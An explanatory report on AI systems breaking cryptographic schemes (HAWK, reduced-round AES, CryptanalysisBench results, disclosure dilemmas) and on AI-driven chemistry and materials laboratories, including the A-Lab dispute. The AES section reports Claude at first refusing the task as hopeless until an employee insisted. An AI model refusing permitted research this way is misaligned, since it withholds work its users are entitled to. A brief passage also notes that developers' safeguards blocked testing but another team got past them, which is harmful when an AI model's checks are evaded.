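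HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, one day after publication. "Basically, HAWK is dead," the Google cryptographer Sophie Schmieg said, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. The designers could have restored the scheme's strength by doubling its parameters, but they judged that it would then no longer be competitive, since its main attraction was its small keys and signatures. qtonicquantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* reports that even the largest version of HAWK had only matched the combined key and signature size of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has already standardized.

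### The attack on reduced-round AES

Anthropic's second result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 puts data through ten rounds of mixing. Cryptanalysts, who search for ways to break ciphers, usually study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Claude sped up the best attack of its type on seven rounds, which dated from 2013, by a factor of 200 to 800. The main saving came from eliminating a stage in which the attacker had to try 256 possible values.

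This attack has no practical use. It requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing under one key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. Speeding up the later calculation does not reduce that time. Green considers the result a small addition to knowledge and far less important than the attack on HAWK.

The AES result is more informative about how people check such claims. Claude at first declined to try, saying nobody could improve on existing attacks. After an employee repeatedly told it to stop looking for easy targets, it came up with the main idea and the attack within about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to gain confidence that the method was right. Nobody can run the whole attack, so Anthropic ran a complete version only on a small AES-like cipher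 with a 24-bit key. For real seven-round AES, it measured the attack's components and projected the total.

The HAWK attack is much easier to check. Anyone can run the code on a fresh HAWK-256 public key and see whether NIST's reference program accepts a message signed with the recovered key. Running an attack is a third kind of check, besides review by a referee and verification by a proof assistant, but it works only for attacks that need little enough computation to run. For the others, Green suggests that Lean proofs could help, though an expert would still have to check the formal statement.

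Anthropic has also reported a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices that forms part of an international standard. The best published attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, but the advance is much larger than the one on AES, and it supports Anthropic's view that less-studied ciphers may have serious undiscovered weaknesses.

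### How well models break ciphers in general

The HAWK and AES results were successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they reveal little about how often a model succeeds. CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues released in July, is a broader test with 191 schemes, most of them from four NIST competitions. Practical attacks are known for 49 of them. For nearly all of the other 142, CryptanalysisBench found no published practical attack, and it includes weakened versions to show partial progress.

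A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries a real attacker could make. The model reads the scheme's code and submits its own attack program, which the benchmark runs against new keys. In some tests, random guessing would be right half the time, so the attack has to succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

| Model | Schemes broken, of the 49 with known practical attacks | Schemes broken in at least one version, of the other 142 | Success rate on the other schemes at full strength |
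|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

The last column overstates the threat to algorithms. Together the models broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength, but ten of these attacks exploited bugs in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in a specification. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the schemes' design.

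SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices, skips a mixing step when the message is empty. Two Claude models independently used this to recover the full secret key with two queries. The designers of KINDI, another encryption scheme, left out a standard safeguard because they believed they had proved that only one encrypted message could lead to any given secret. The claim was false, and Mythos 5 used the error to recover the key. Formalizing the proof in a proof assistant would probably have exposed the mistake before the designers submitted the scheme. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

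High scores on the 49 schemes with known attacks may partly reflect memorization, because nearly all of those attacks were published before the models were trained. The scheme AIMer offers a partial control, because the most efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoff. No model reproduced that attack, and the models that succeeded against AIMer used a simpler method that needs more data.

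Mythos 5 was limited more by time than by insight. When Fluri and colleagues gave it sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes, and the number of other schemes it broke in some version rose from 61 to 75. In most of the newly solved cases, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run but needed more time to write or finish the attack. Even in the longer runs, full-strength schemes remained out of reach of genuine cryptanalysis, since most of the additional successes against them again exploited bugs.

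The models in the table date from mid-2026 or earlier, and progress had been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had broken only nine of the 49. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the developers' safeguards blocked the work, and they could test Mythos 5 only because some of the team work at Anthropic. Such safeguards may stop an attacker, but they also keep outsiders from measuring what the newest models can do. Another team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK, so the safeguards evidently did not stop everyone.

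### Finding weak schemes before anyone uses them

The withdrawal of HAWK was good for internet security. NIST runs its competitions so that people will attack the candidates, and Liu (2025) invited them to do so in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. NIST's report on the second round had also encouraged further analysis of the assumptions behind HAWK. If Claude had found the same symmetry ten years later, browsers and payment terminals might already have been using the scheme.

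People have caught weak candidates late in the process too. SIKE had reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition when researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a laptop. AI makes this kind of review easier. Green thinks the timing is nearly ideal, because the world is now moving from older public-key schemes to post-quantum ones and can still change its choices.

This benefit is uneven, because a competition leads many experts to examine a scheme, while plenty of ciphers already in use have never had that scrutiny. A model could find weaknesses in those too, but only after they have been adopted. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* notes that the White House has a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, but no equivalent for reviewing cryptography. For now, whether anyone audits a little-known cipher depends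 largely on whether an AI company or an academic finds it interesting.

### What the closest vector result proves

AI can also help prove that attackers face a hard problem. One of the ten results OpenAI published in August concerns the closest vector problem, the task of finding the lattice point nearest to a given target.

This is easy with a good basis. If the steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the target is (2.3, 4.8), rounding gives the nearest point, (2, 5). The steps (5, 2) and (7, 3) are a bad basis for the same lattice because they are long and nearly parallel. The target equals −26.7 times the first step plus 19.4 times the second. Rounding to −27 and 19 gives (−2, 3), which is about 13 times as far from the target as (2, 5). In the simplest lattice encryption schemes, the secret key is a good basis and the public key is a bad one.

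An approximate solution within a factor of 13 is a lattice point at most 13 times as far from the target as the nearest one. OpenAI's theorem shows that finding an approximate solution is NP-hard even when the allowed factor grows as a fixed power of n, the number of dimensions. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast method. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* describes an earlier result for a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

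*Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (Gao, 2026) gives OpenAI's exponent as 1/400. For n = 1,000, the factor n^(1/400) is only about 1.02, so the theorem concerned solutions almost as good as the best. In a manuscript dated 7 August, Song raised the exponent to any value below 1/2. For n = 1,000, this allows factors approaching 32, so the result covers much cruder solutions. The exponent probably cannot go much higher. Gao explains that for factors around √n, whether or not a near enough point exists, the correct answer has a proof that is quick to check. If the problem were NP-hard at those factors, every problem in the class NP would have such proofs for both yes and no answers, which few experts expect.

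The theorem means that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can quickly find such good approximations for every lattice and every target. This limit applies to AI systems as much as to people. But the theorem does not show that any deployed scheme is secure. NP-hardness guarantees only that some cases are hard, while encryption needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to break. The security arguments for lattice encryption also generally involve approximation factors larger than √n, which the theorem does not cover. Finally, the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it does not establish how much computation an attack on a key of a particular size would need.

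Real schemes also use special lattices, because their regular structure keeps keys small and calculations fast. The theorem does not rule out a shortcut that works only for those lattices. HAWK had such a weakness, a symmetry that an arbitrary lattice would not have. Lattice problems can therefore be hard in general even when one scheme can be attacked, and OpenAI's theorem did not change the security of the lattice schemes that people use.

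### If a model breaks a system in use

None of these attacks endangered a deployed system. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model finds an attack that does, and leaves the answer for academia, government and industry to work out together. If a model discovered how to break a widely used public-key scheme in a day on a rented server, the model's developer could publish the method at once, warn some of those affected first, or keep it secret.

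Immediate publication lets everyone check the claim. When a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattice schemes in 2024, reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw (*Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). If only a few officials and companies had heard the claim, they might have spent months preparing to replace sound algorithms. But publication also helps people improve an attack that works. After the attack on SIKE appeared, another expert soon cut the time needed to break SIKE's low-security version to ten minutes. This did no harm because SIKE was only a candidate and had no users. If a scheme were already in use, criminals would have the improved method long before many devices had a replacement.

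Coordinated disclosure means telling those affected by a weakness before making it public. Anthropic did this with HAWK, informing the designers in June, about a month before publication. The designers were a small team with no users to protect. For a cipher in use, those affected would include makers of browsers, phones, bank cards and industrial equipment, probably too many people to keep a secret for long. They would also need much more time than the few weeks in which companies can often patch a software bug. The US government's timeline for replacing algorithms that quantum computers could break runs to 2035, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. Disclosure customs that assume a quick patch do not fit this case, so it meets both the route and coverage conditions for a distinct question.

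An urgent request to stop using a cipher would also reveal that it had a weakness. That alone could help attackers, because it would suggest where to direct their computing power. Rumours prompted OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems in a similar way.

Keeping the method secret avoids this only if nobody leaks it and nobody else has the same idea. A short idea that uses familiar tools is easy to rediscover. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to develop a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route. qtonicquantum dates the draft of that attack to 17 July, after Anthropic had told HAWK's designers but before it told the public.

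Something similar happened with Shor's algorithm, which a quantum computer could use to break RSA. EtherWorld reports that researchers reconstructed an improvement that Google had withheld. A participant in the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) had already called Google's figures unsurprising, because an earlier paper had explained how to reach similar ones for RSA. These cases can't establish how often secrecy works, since nobody hears about the ideas that stay secret. But if one company's model can find an attack for $100,000, a rival's next model may well find it too.

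Delay also exposes more encrypted messages, because anyone who records what people send with the broken scheme in the meantime can read it once they learn the method. Anthropic shared its July findings with the US government before publication, which gives defenders a head start. The risk is that governments intercept other people's communications as well as protecting their own, and may prefer a weakness to stay open.

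The most defensible course is probably to announce which scheme is broken, prove it without revealing the method, and publish the method after a short, fixed delay. For a signature scheme, the discoverer could prove the claim by signing a message with a key that a volunteer had kept secret. The announcement would still prompt others to look for the method, and many devices would not have a replacement scheme in time.

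Preparation can reduce the damage more than any choice made after the discovery. The essay in Communications of the ACM recommends hybrid cryptography, which combines several algorithms so that security depends on the strongest. For example, two computers can derive a session key from one secret exchanged with an older algorithm and another exchanged with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both. This requires some extra data and computing, and it does not protect messages people sent before adopting it.

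## How AI systems find and make molecules and materials

Unlike an attack on a cipher, which is ready to use once someone has written the program, a molecule designed on a computer has to be made before it can do anything. Chemists usually get from an idea to a substance by repeating a cycle in which they propose a candidate, predict its properties, plan and carry out a synthesis, measure the product and choose the next experiment. Jensen (2025) describes how automated laboratories combine robots with machine learning throughout this cycle.

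Without such tools the cycle is slow, and according to Roch (2025), chemists often vary one factor at a time, which can miss the best conditions. Suppose a reaction in solvent A yields 40 percent at 60°C and 30 percent at 90°C, while in solvent B it yields 20 percent at 60°C and 80 percent at 90°C. A chemist who starts with solvent A at 60°C will see the yield fall after changing either the temperature or the solvent alone, and has to change both at once to reach 80 percent.

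In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one, a company based in Warsaw and San Francisco, completed the whole cycle in a month. They connected Google's model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, the Molecule.one AI platform that plans experiments and directs the company's robotic laboratory.

### Proposing a candidate

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes two main families, transformers and diffusion models. A transformer, the design behind chatbots, can write a new molecule as a line of text by predicting one symbol after another. In one common notation, ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen. A diffusion model can start from randomly placed atoms and shift them step by step until they form a plausible structure. A plausible structure may still be unstable,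 useless or impossible to make.

Language models can also propose what to study. In Co-Scientist, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in May, several agents generate, debate and revise hypotheses. Coley (2026) thinks the opportunities beyond efficiency lie in using such tools to ask better questions.

To test this ability, Molecule.one and Google asked the system for ideas for a new reaction instead of specifying one. The system could consider promising new reagents, but every step had to take place in a single vessel, known as a one-pot reaction, to keep costs down. It produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days.

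The idea was to join two common kinds of building block, amines and aldehydes, through a nitrogen atom and then remove the nitrogen. If R and R′ stand for the rest of each molecule, the steps are

R–NH₂ + OHC–R′ → R–NH–CH₂–R′ → R–CH₂–R′

The first step is a standard reaction. In the second, the nitrogen leaves and the carbon atoms on either side of it bond directly to each other. Many drugs contain this kind of carbon–carbon bond.

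Accounts differ on how much of this the system chose. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* credits Gemini and Maria with conceiving the process, while РБК-Україна writes that the researchers set the task of removing a nitrogen atom. The first account is more impressive because finding a worthwhile problem is often harder than planning experiments for a given one.

### Predicting properties and outcomes

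Chemists would like to discard bad candidates before spending any material on them. In principle quantum mechanics can supply the properties of a molecule from the behaviour of its electrons, but accurate calculations take too long for large molecules or long lists of candidates. The traditional shortcut is a force field, a formula that gives the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. A simple one treats each bond as a spring:

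E = ½k(x − x₀)²

Here x is the length of the bond, x₀ its resting length and k its stiffness. The formula is very quick to calculate, but it treats the bond as a spring that never breaks, so it can't describe a reaction in which bonds break.

A machine-learned force field replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the results of quantum calculations. Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026) present these networks as a way to combine the speed of imprecise methods with the accuracy of slow ones. The networks are most reliable for arrangements of atoms like those in their training data, which is a drawback when searching for new molecules or materials.

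Predicting whether a reaction will work in a flask is a different task, since the result also depends on solvents, impurities and side reactions. Models that do this learn mostly from past experimental results. Molecule.one claims that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and Maria still missed the incompatibility that spoiled the first round in October.

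### Planning a synthesis

To plan how to make a molecule, software usually works backwards from it. The software looks for a bond that a known reaction could have formed, splits the molecule there, and repeats this on the pieces until it reaches substances that a supplier sells. For aspirin, one step leads back to salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, but a complicated drug may need a dozen steps with many options at each.

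Planning a synthesis resembles searching for a formal proof, except that there is no kernel to reject invalid steps, so a planning model can propose a reaction that will never work. Molecule.one's chemists have addressed this by using a varied set of models to score each proposed reaction. A step has to score well on more than one model, though even then its success is only a prediction.

A route also needs a procedure that gives the amounts, temperatures, times and order in which to add things. MOSAIC, a system from Yale University, writes such procedures using thousands of models, each specialized in one area of chemistry. Digital Watch's *Yale researchers unveil AI platform for faster chemistry discovery* reports that researchers used MOSAIC to make more than 35 new compounds, including drugs, catalysts and materials. The system also estimates how uncertain each procedure is, so a chemist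 can start with the ones most likely to succeed.

For the October project, Maria took 30 minutes on 12 October to plan 384 experiments. A standard laboratory plate has 384 small wells that serve as tiny flasks. Each experiment tested a pair of starting compounds, because a reaction is more useful if it works on many of them. Chemists then adjusted the plan, and the robots ran it two days later.

### Giving the plan to a robot

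A robot needs far more explicit instructions than a person does. A chemist told to "stir and heat for two hours" knows to close the vial first, but a robot's program must include that step. Coscientist, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2023, was an early attempt to use language models to write such programs. NSF's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* explains that Coscientist's modules could search for information on compounds, read lab equipment manuals and write code to control the equipment.

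Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested 20 versions of their AutoLabs software on five experiments, running each version ten times. The experiments ranged from preparing a simple calibration sample to running a timed reaction across several plates. According to R&D World, the final version produced instructions that loaded successfully every time for four of the five experiments, but the physical robot fully executed only two of them.

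Instructions can load on a laboratory instrument without errors and still omit a necessary step, such as stirring. AutoLabs looks for such mistakes by giving a language model the finished instructions and a checklist, which includes items such as whether units are consistent. It can repeat this check until the model finds nothing more to correct. An expert engineer who worked with the system improved the results considerably but also overlooked errors, including missing stirring speeds, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an accidental delay that disabled a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got less accurate results than the system did alone. A person in the loop therefore has to know both the chemistry and the machine to be a useful safeguard, although this evidence comes from one laboratory with one instrument.

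### Measuring the product and correcting the plan

After the reactions, the laboratory has to find out what is in each well. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* lists liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry among its methods. The chromatograph pushes a dissolved mixture through a column, where different substances travel at different speeds, and the mass spectrometer measures how heavy their molecules are. If the planned product weighs 250 units and the spectrometer detects nothing of that weight, the reaction has probably failed.

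Maria analysed the October results six days after the robots had run the plate. Some promising intermediate products had formed, but the nitrogen was still in place. According to TechCrunch's report, which Internetua published in Ukrainian, the chemists then tested the products and traced the problem to the two incompatible ingredients. Nearly every well contained both, so the round had largely repeated one mistake. A trial of a few wells might have revealed the mistake with a fraction of the material.

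One experiment had worked without the troublesome ingredient. The chemists did several experiments by hand and told Gemini and Maria to replace the ingredient and vary the other conditions. The second automated round gave the product in 37 of 96 attempts. In one of the last runs, six of seven one-pot reactions succeeded. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting compounds. Inc. Russia reports a total of 52 different products and says the method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialized alternative.

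The 37 successes are a count of experiments, not a measure of yield, so a well with very little product could count the same as a well full of it. Of the 52 products, 39 had no exact match in two commercial catalogues, which *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. This is useful evidence of novelty, but a compound can be missing from a catalogue and still appear in an old paper.

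The preprint also reports that the AI misread some of the scientific papers it cited. People supplied the general direction, adjusted the first plan, worked out why it had failed and decided what to change. The companies' term "near-autonomous" is fair for the planning and running of experiments, but it overstates the AI's role in diagnosing the failure.

### Choosing the next experiment

In October people and a language model chose the second round together. Many automated laboratories leave this step to an algorithm, most often Bayesian optimization, which Jensen calls the predominant method. The algorithm uses the results so far to predict the yield of every untried set of conditions, along with how uncertain each prediction is. A simple rule then gives each set a score:

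score = predicted yield + κ × uncertainty

The number κ sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. Suppose κ is 1 and the predicted yield is 60 percent, give or take 5, for conditions A and 50 percent, give or take 20, for conditions B. A scores 65 and B scores 70, so the laboratory tries B first even though A has the higher predicted yield. If B yields 45 percent, its uncertainty nearly disappears and the laboratory tries A next. If κ were 0, the algorithm would always pick the conditions with the highest predicted yield and might never try others.

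The method can handle choices between named options as well as quantities such as temperature. *Autonomous Optimization of Discrete Reaction Parameters* (2025) describes a robot that chose among solvents, bases and ligands (molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and alter its behaviour) to make a molecule with two reactive sites react at only one. In an earlier project at the University of Illinois, an algorithm and an automated synthesis machine searched for conditions that work across a difficult class of reactions, and doubled the average yield in two months.

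Sometimes researchers want to improve the model rather than the yield. In active learning, the algorithm picks the experiments from which the model should learn the most, including ones likely to fail. Souza (2025), in *Applying Active Learning toward Building a Generalizable Model for Ni Photoredox Cross-Electrophile*, applied this to a reaction that uses nickel and light to join carbon fragments. The reaction is fairly new, so the literature contains little data on it. The experiments all used one set of conditions and varied the starting materials, so the model can help a chemist choose what to combine but not how to run the reaction.

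These algorithms search only among the options people give them. If the incompatible ingredient in October had been a fixed part of the recipe, Bayesian optimization would have kept adjusting everything else. The chemists solved the problem by asking why the reaction failed, which is a different kind of reasoning.

### The June project in the same laboratory

OpenAI and Molecule.one had already worked together on a larger project, described in *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026). GPT-5.4 and Maria generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four of the best for testing. OpenAI has reported one of the four in detail. It concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which forms bonds between carbon and nitrogen but works badly for primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds important in medicine. The proposal was to add a mild oxidant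 such as TEMPO.

Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, and the share of reactions that yielded more than 30 percent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 percent. According to R&D World, this is partly because TEMPO suppresses a side reaction that destroys one of the two starting materials. The second round showed that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO works nearly as well. Chemists repeated 14 combinations by hand at normal laboratory scale, and 11 gave more product with the additive.

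An average yield of 25 percent is still low, and the additive improves a known reaction, whereas the October project aimed at a new one. But thousands of tests across varied starting materials are better evidence of a general effect than the handful a chemist could run by hand. The chemists' largest correction to the plan was to rule out DMSO, a common solvent, because they feared it would react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison. In the October project, nobody made the equivalent correction in time. Two of the other three proposals worked in the laboratory, and the third did not.

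### Materials, catalysts and proteins

The same cycle applies to solid materials, though the laboratory work differs. In 2023, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind gave an automated laboratory a list of 57 materials to make by mixing and heating powders. TechCrunch reported 36 successes, but other chemists have disputed whether the products were new. Because people supplied the list, the project tested how well the system could make materials more than how well it could invent them.

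*AI molecular catalysis* (Tan, Yang and Luo, 2025) describes the use of AI in catalysis, from designing catalysts to running experiments. Catalysts, which speed up reactions without being used up, suit this kind of search because a small change to a ligand can have a large effect that is hard to predict, and a robot can score each candidate by the yield it gives.

The largest run by number of experiments was in biology. GPT-5 and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried out 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory to make protein production cheaper. They used cell-free protein synthesis, in which the working parts of cells make proteins in a tube without living cells. This differs from the chemical synthesis in the other cases because the biological machinery builds the protein and the model only adjusts the mixture around it. The run is good evidence that a model can manage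 a long series of experiments, but weak evidence that it can work out how to make an unfamiliar molecule.

### What limits the pace

The robots' work accounted for little of the time the Molecule.one projects took. The laboratory can run 12,000 reactions a week, so the June project's 10,080 reactions would take about six days at full capacity, but the project took three months. The October project's 384, 96 and seven experiments would take about seven hours in total.

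Even this laboratory seldom runs at full speed. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction Campaign?* (2025) reports just over 200,000 reactions in twelve months, an average of about a third of its full speed of 12,000 a week. The company's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told TechCrunch that people who automate one part of a laboratory tend to find the next bottleneck nearby.

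Reagents are one such bottleneck. Small volumes help a great deal, since 10,000 reactions of ten microlitres each total only a tenth of a litre. But the robot can use only what someone has bought and loaded, and in the June project people still helped to prepare the reagents and supplies. Handling powders and separating liquids are also much harder for robots than dispensing measured amounts of a solution.

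Instruments also limit the pace. If a chromatograph needs five minutes per sample, 384 samples take 32 hours, and analysing a week's 12,000 reactions would require six chromatographs running day and night. At the pace of the Polish Academy of Sciences' robot, analysing one 384-sample plate would take more than a week.

Purification is often slower still. A finished reaction contains leftover starting material, by-products and solvent as well as the product, which a chemist has to separate out before testing it as a drug. Each new substance may need a different method. High-throughput laboratories avoid much of this work by estimating the yield from the unpurified mixture, which is good enough for comparing reactions. Chemists still repeat selected reactions by hand on a larger scale to be confident of the result, and no model has made that step much faster.

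## How chemical claims are checked, and why no proof assistant can settle them

Chemists want several kinds of evidence for a new substance, and repeating the reaction by hand provides only one. For a solid material, a calculation often first predicts that the compound is stable. A laboratory then makes it, someone identifies the product by measurement, and a second laboratory makes it again. AI systems now do much of the work in the first three steps, and each step can go wrong in a different way.

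### From a prediction to a powder

A compound is stable if its atoms cannot lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose a candidate has an energy of −2.05 electronvolts per atom, and the best mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition has −2.00. The candidate is then stable by 0.05 electronvolts (50 meV) per atom. If someone later finds a competing mixture at −2.08, the candidate's energy is 30 meV per atom too high, and it could decompose. A mistake about one compound can therefore change whether related compounds are judged stable.

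The A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that tried to make 57 materials in 2023, ran into such mistakes. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that every attempt at one target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced the simpler compound LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but the calculations put its energy 120 meV per atom above that of the most stable alternative. If the calculations were wrong about LaMnO₃, the target may never have been stable.

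These calculations also describe a crystal at absolute zero, with each element in its own set of positions. In a furnace, similar atoms often swap places at random, which chemists call disorder. In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, the two metals share the same positions. Heat favours such mixing. The stable form at a given temperature is the one with the lowest free energy. When two elements share positions equally at 1,000 kelvin, random mixing lowers the free energy by about 60 meV per shared position, which can outweigh the lower energy of an ordered arrangement.

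Making the compound is a separate problem, and failing to make it is weak evidence that it cannot exist. The A-Lab's robots mixed powders, heated them for four hours and measured the product. Of the 353 recipes they tried, 30 percent gave the intended compound. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets the lab failed to make. When people reground some of the samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

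Failed recipes are still worth publishing. At a success rate of 30 percent, about 106 recipes worked and 247 did not. The A-Lab's recipe models were trained on 33,343 procedures from published papers, and chemists mostly publish procedures that worked, so the training data for such models contain few examples of what to avoid.

### What a diffraction pattern shows

The usual way to identify a crystalline powder is X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

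λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d the distance between layers and θ the angle at which the X-rays strike them. With a common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and layers 4.20 ångströms apart, θ is about 10.6 degrees. Instruments record 2θ, so the peak appears at 21.1 degrees. The full pattern of peaks is characteristic of the structure.

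Different structures can produce nearly the same X-ray diffraction pattern. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 of them while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping one for the other barely changes the pattern. In a mixture, the strong peaks of one substance can hide the weak peaks of another. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) explains that several combinations of known substances may fit one pattern, and that the pattern alone is then not enough to tell which combination is present.

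Chemists interpret a pattern by Rietveld refinement, in which software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A common measure of the mismatch is

R = 100 × √( Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ wy² )

where y is the measured intensity at each angle, ŷ the calculated intensity and w a weight that gives precise measurements more influence. A low R does not prove the structure. Suppose the intensity at one angle is 100 and the model gives 90, so that R for that point is 10. If the instrument adds a background of 900 to the measurement and the model includes it, the values become 1,000 and 990 and R falls to 1, although the model describes the crystal no better. Wu and Sun (2026), in *AutoXRD*, warn that a wrong model on weak data can score better than an excellent model on precise data.

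Software that reads these patterns can also look better in tests than it is in use when the test data resemble the training data. Fei and colleagues cite a neural network trained on about 700,000 simulated patterns. It reached 98.5 percent accuracy on single substances when given their elements, but 80 percent on experimental scans.

### Why a good predictor can still be mostly wrong

If makeable compounds are rare, most of the candidates that a fairly accurate model approves may be bad. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates are truly makeable. A model finds 90 percent of those and wrongly passes 5 percent of the rest:

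- Good candidates passed: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Bad candidates passed: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- Share of good ones: 90 / (90 + 495) = 90 / 585, or about 15 percent

Finding every makeable compound would raise that share only to 17 percent, but cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent.

A laboratory can filter the list further. Suppose it makes all 90 good candidates and its software wrongly reports success for 5 percent of the 495 bad ones. It would then announce about 115 compounds, of which 78 percent would be real. But this works only if the laboratory's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both overlook disorder, the same candidates will pass both. The A-Lab was exposed to this problem because it used computed structures in which every element had its own positions to simulate the patterns it expected to see.

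Using a second model to check a chemical prediction only produces another prediction. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) screened 554,054 structures that Google DeepMind's GNoME system had predicted to be stable, using a model that predicts which structures chemists can make. Only 92,310 passed. Chemists had recently made 17 structures in the dataset, which is encouraging, but those successes cannot show how many of the 92,310 passed by mistake. The model also cannot handle compounds in which elements share positions at random.

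### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, the A-Lab paper published in Nature on 29 November 2023, claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of operation. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon posted on X about what he called "very serious problems" with the work. In December Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, posted further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a higher-quality refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

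Palgrave and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a fuller reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The team examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help, and counted errors in the 36 that each made up more than half of their sample. They found at least one error in 35 of these. In 18 cases the fit was too poor to rely on. In 24 cases the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, with no evidence that the product was ordered. In eight cases the structure used for the fit differed from the predicted one, and three compounds were already in a standard database.

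One example is Mg₃NiO₄. The prediction placed magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked that peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. The A-Lab's value of 4.203 is about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected if nickel had replaced a quarter of the magnesium atoms. The robots and the people who helped them had probably made a powder with the right composition, but chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

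Five other products contained lead, antimony and a third metal. Leeman and colleagues concluded that they were probably disordered compounds, related to the pigment Naples yellow, that chemists had described in the 1980s.

The reanalysis used measurements reconstructed from published graphs, which were poorer than the original data, and it did not claim that its own fits were definitive. Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not involved, thought the A-Lab's approach was worthy of publication at a high level. But she told Chemistry World that the AI had mistaken substituted versions of the same compound for new ones, and that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the laboratory had made.

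The *Author Correction* (2026) settled part of the dispute. Szymanski and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes from 57 targets. After refining the patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones.

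The correction concedes the critics' main point about novelty but not their view that most of the identifications were wrong. Its 36 successes are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The two sides still disagree partly because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of the target, whereas the critics wanted evidence of the ordered compound that the database had predicted. The disagreement over poor fits is harder to resolve because Szymanski and colleagues had the original measurements, the critics had only their reconstructions, and neither analysis tested whether another laboratory would obtain the same powders.

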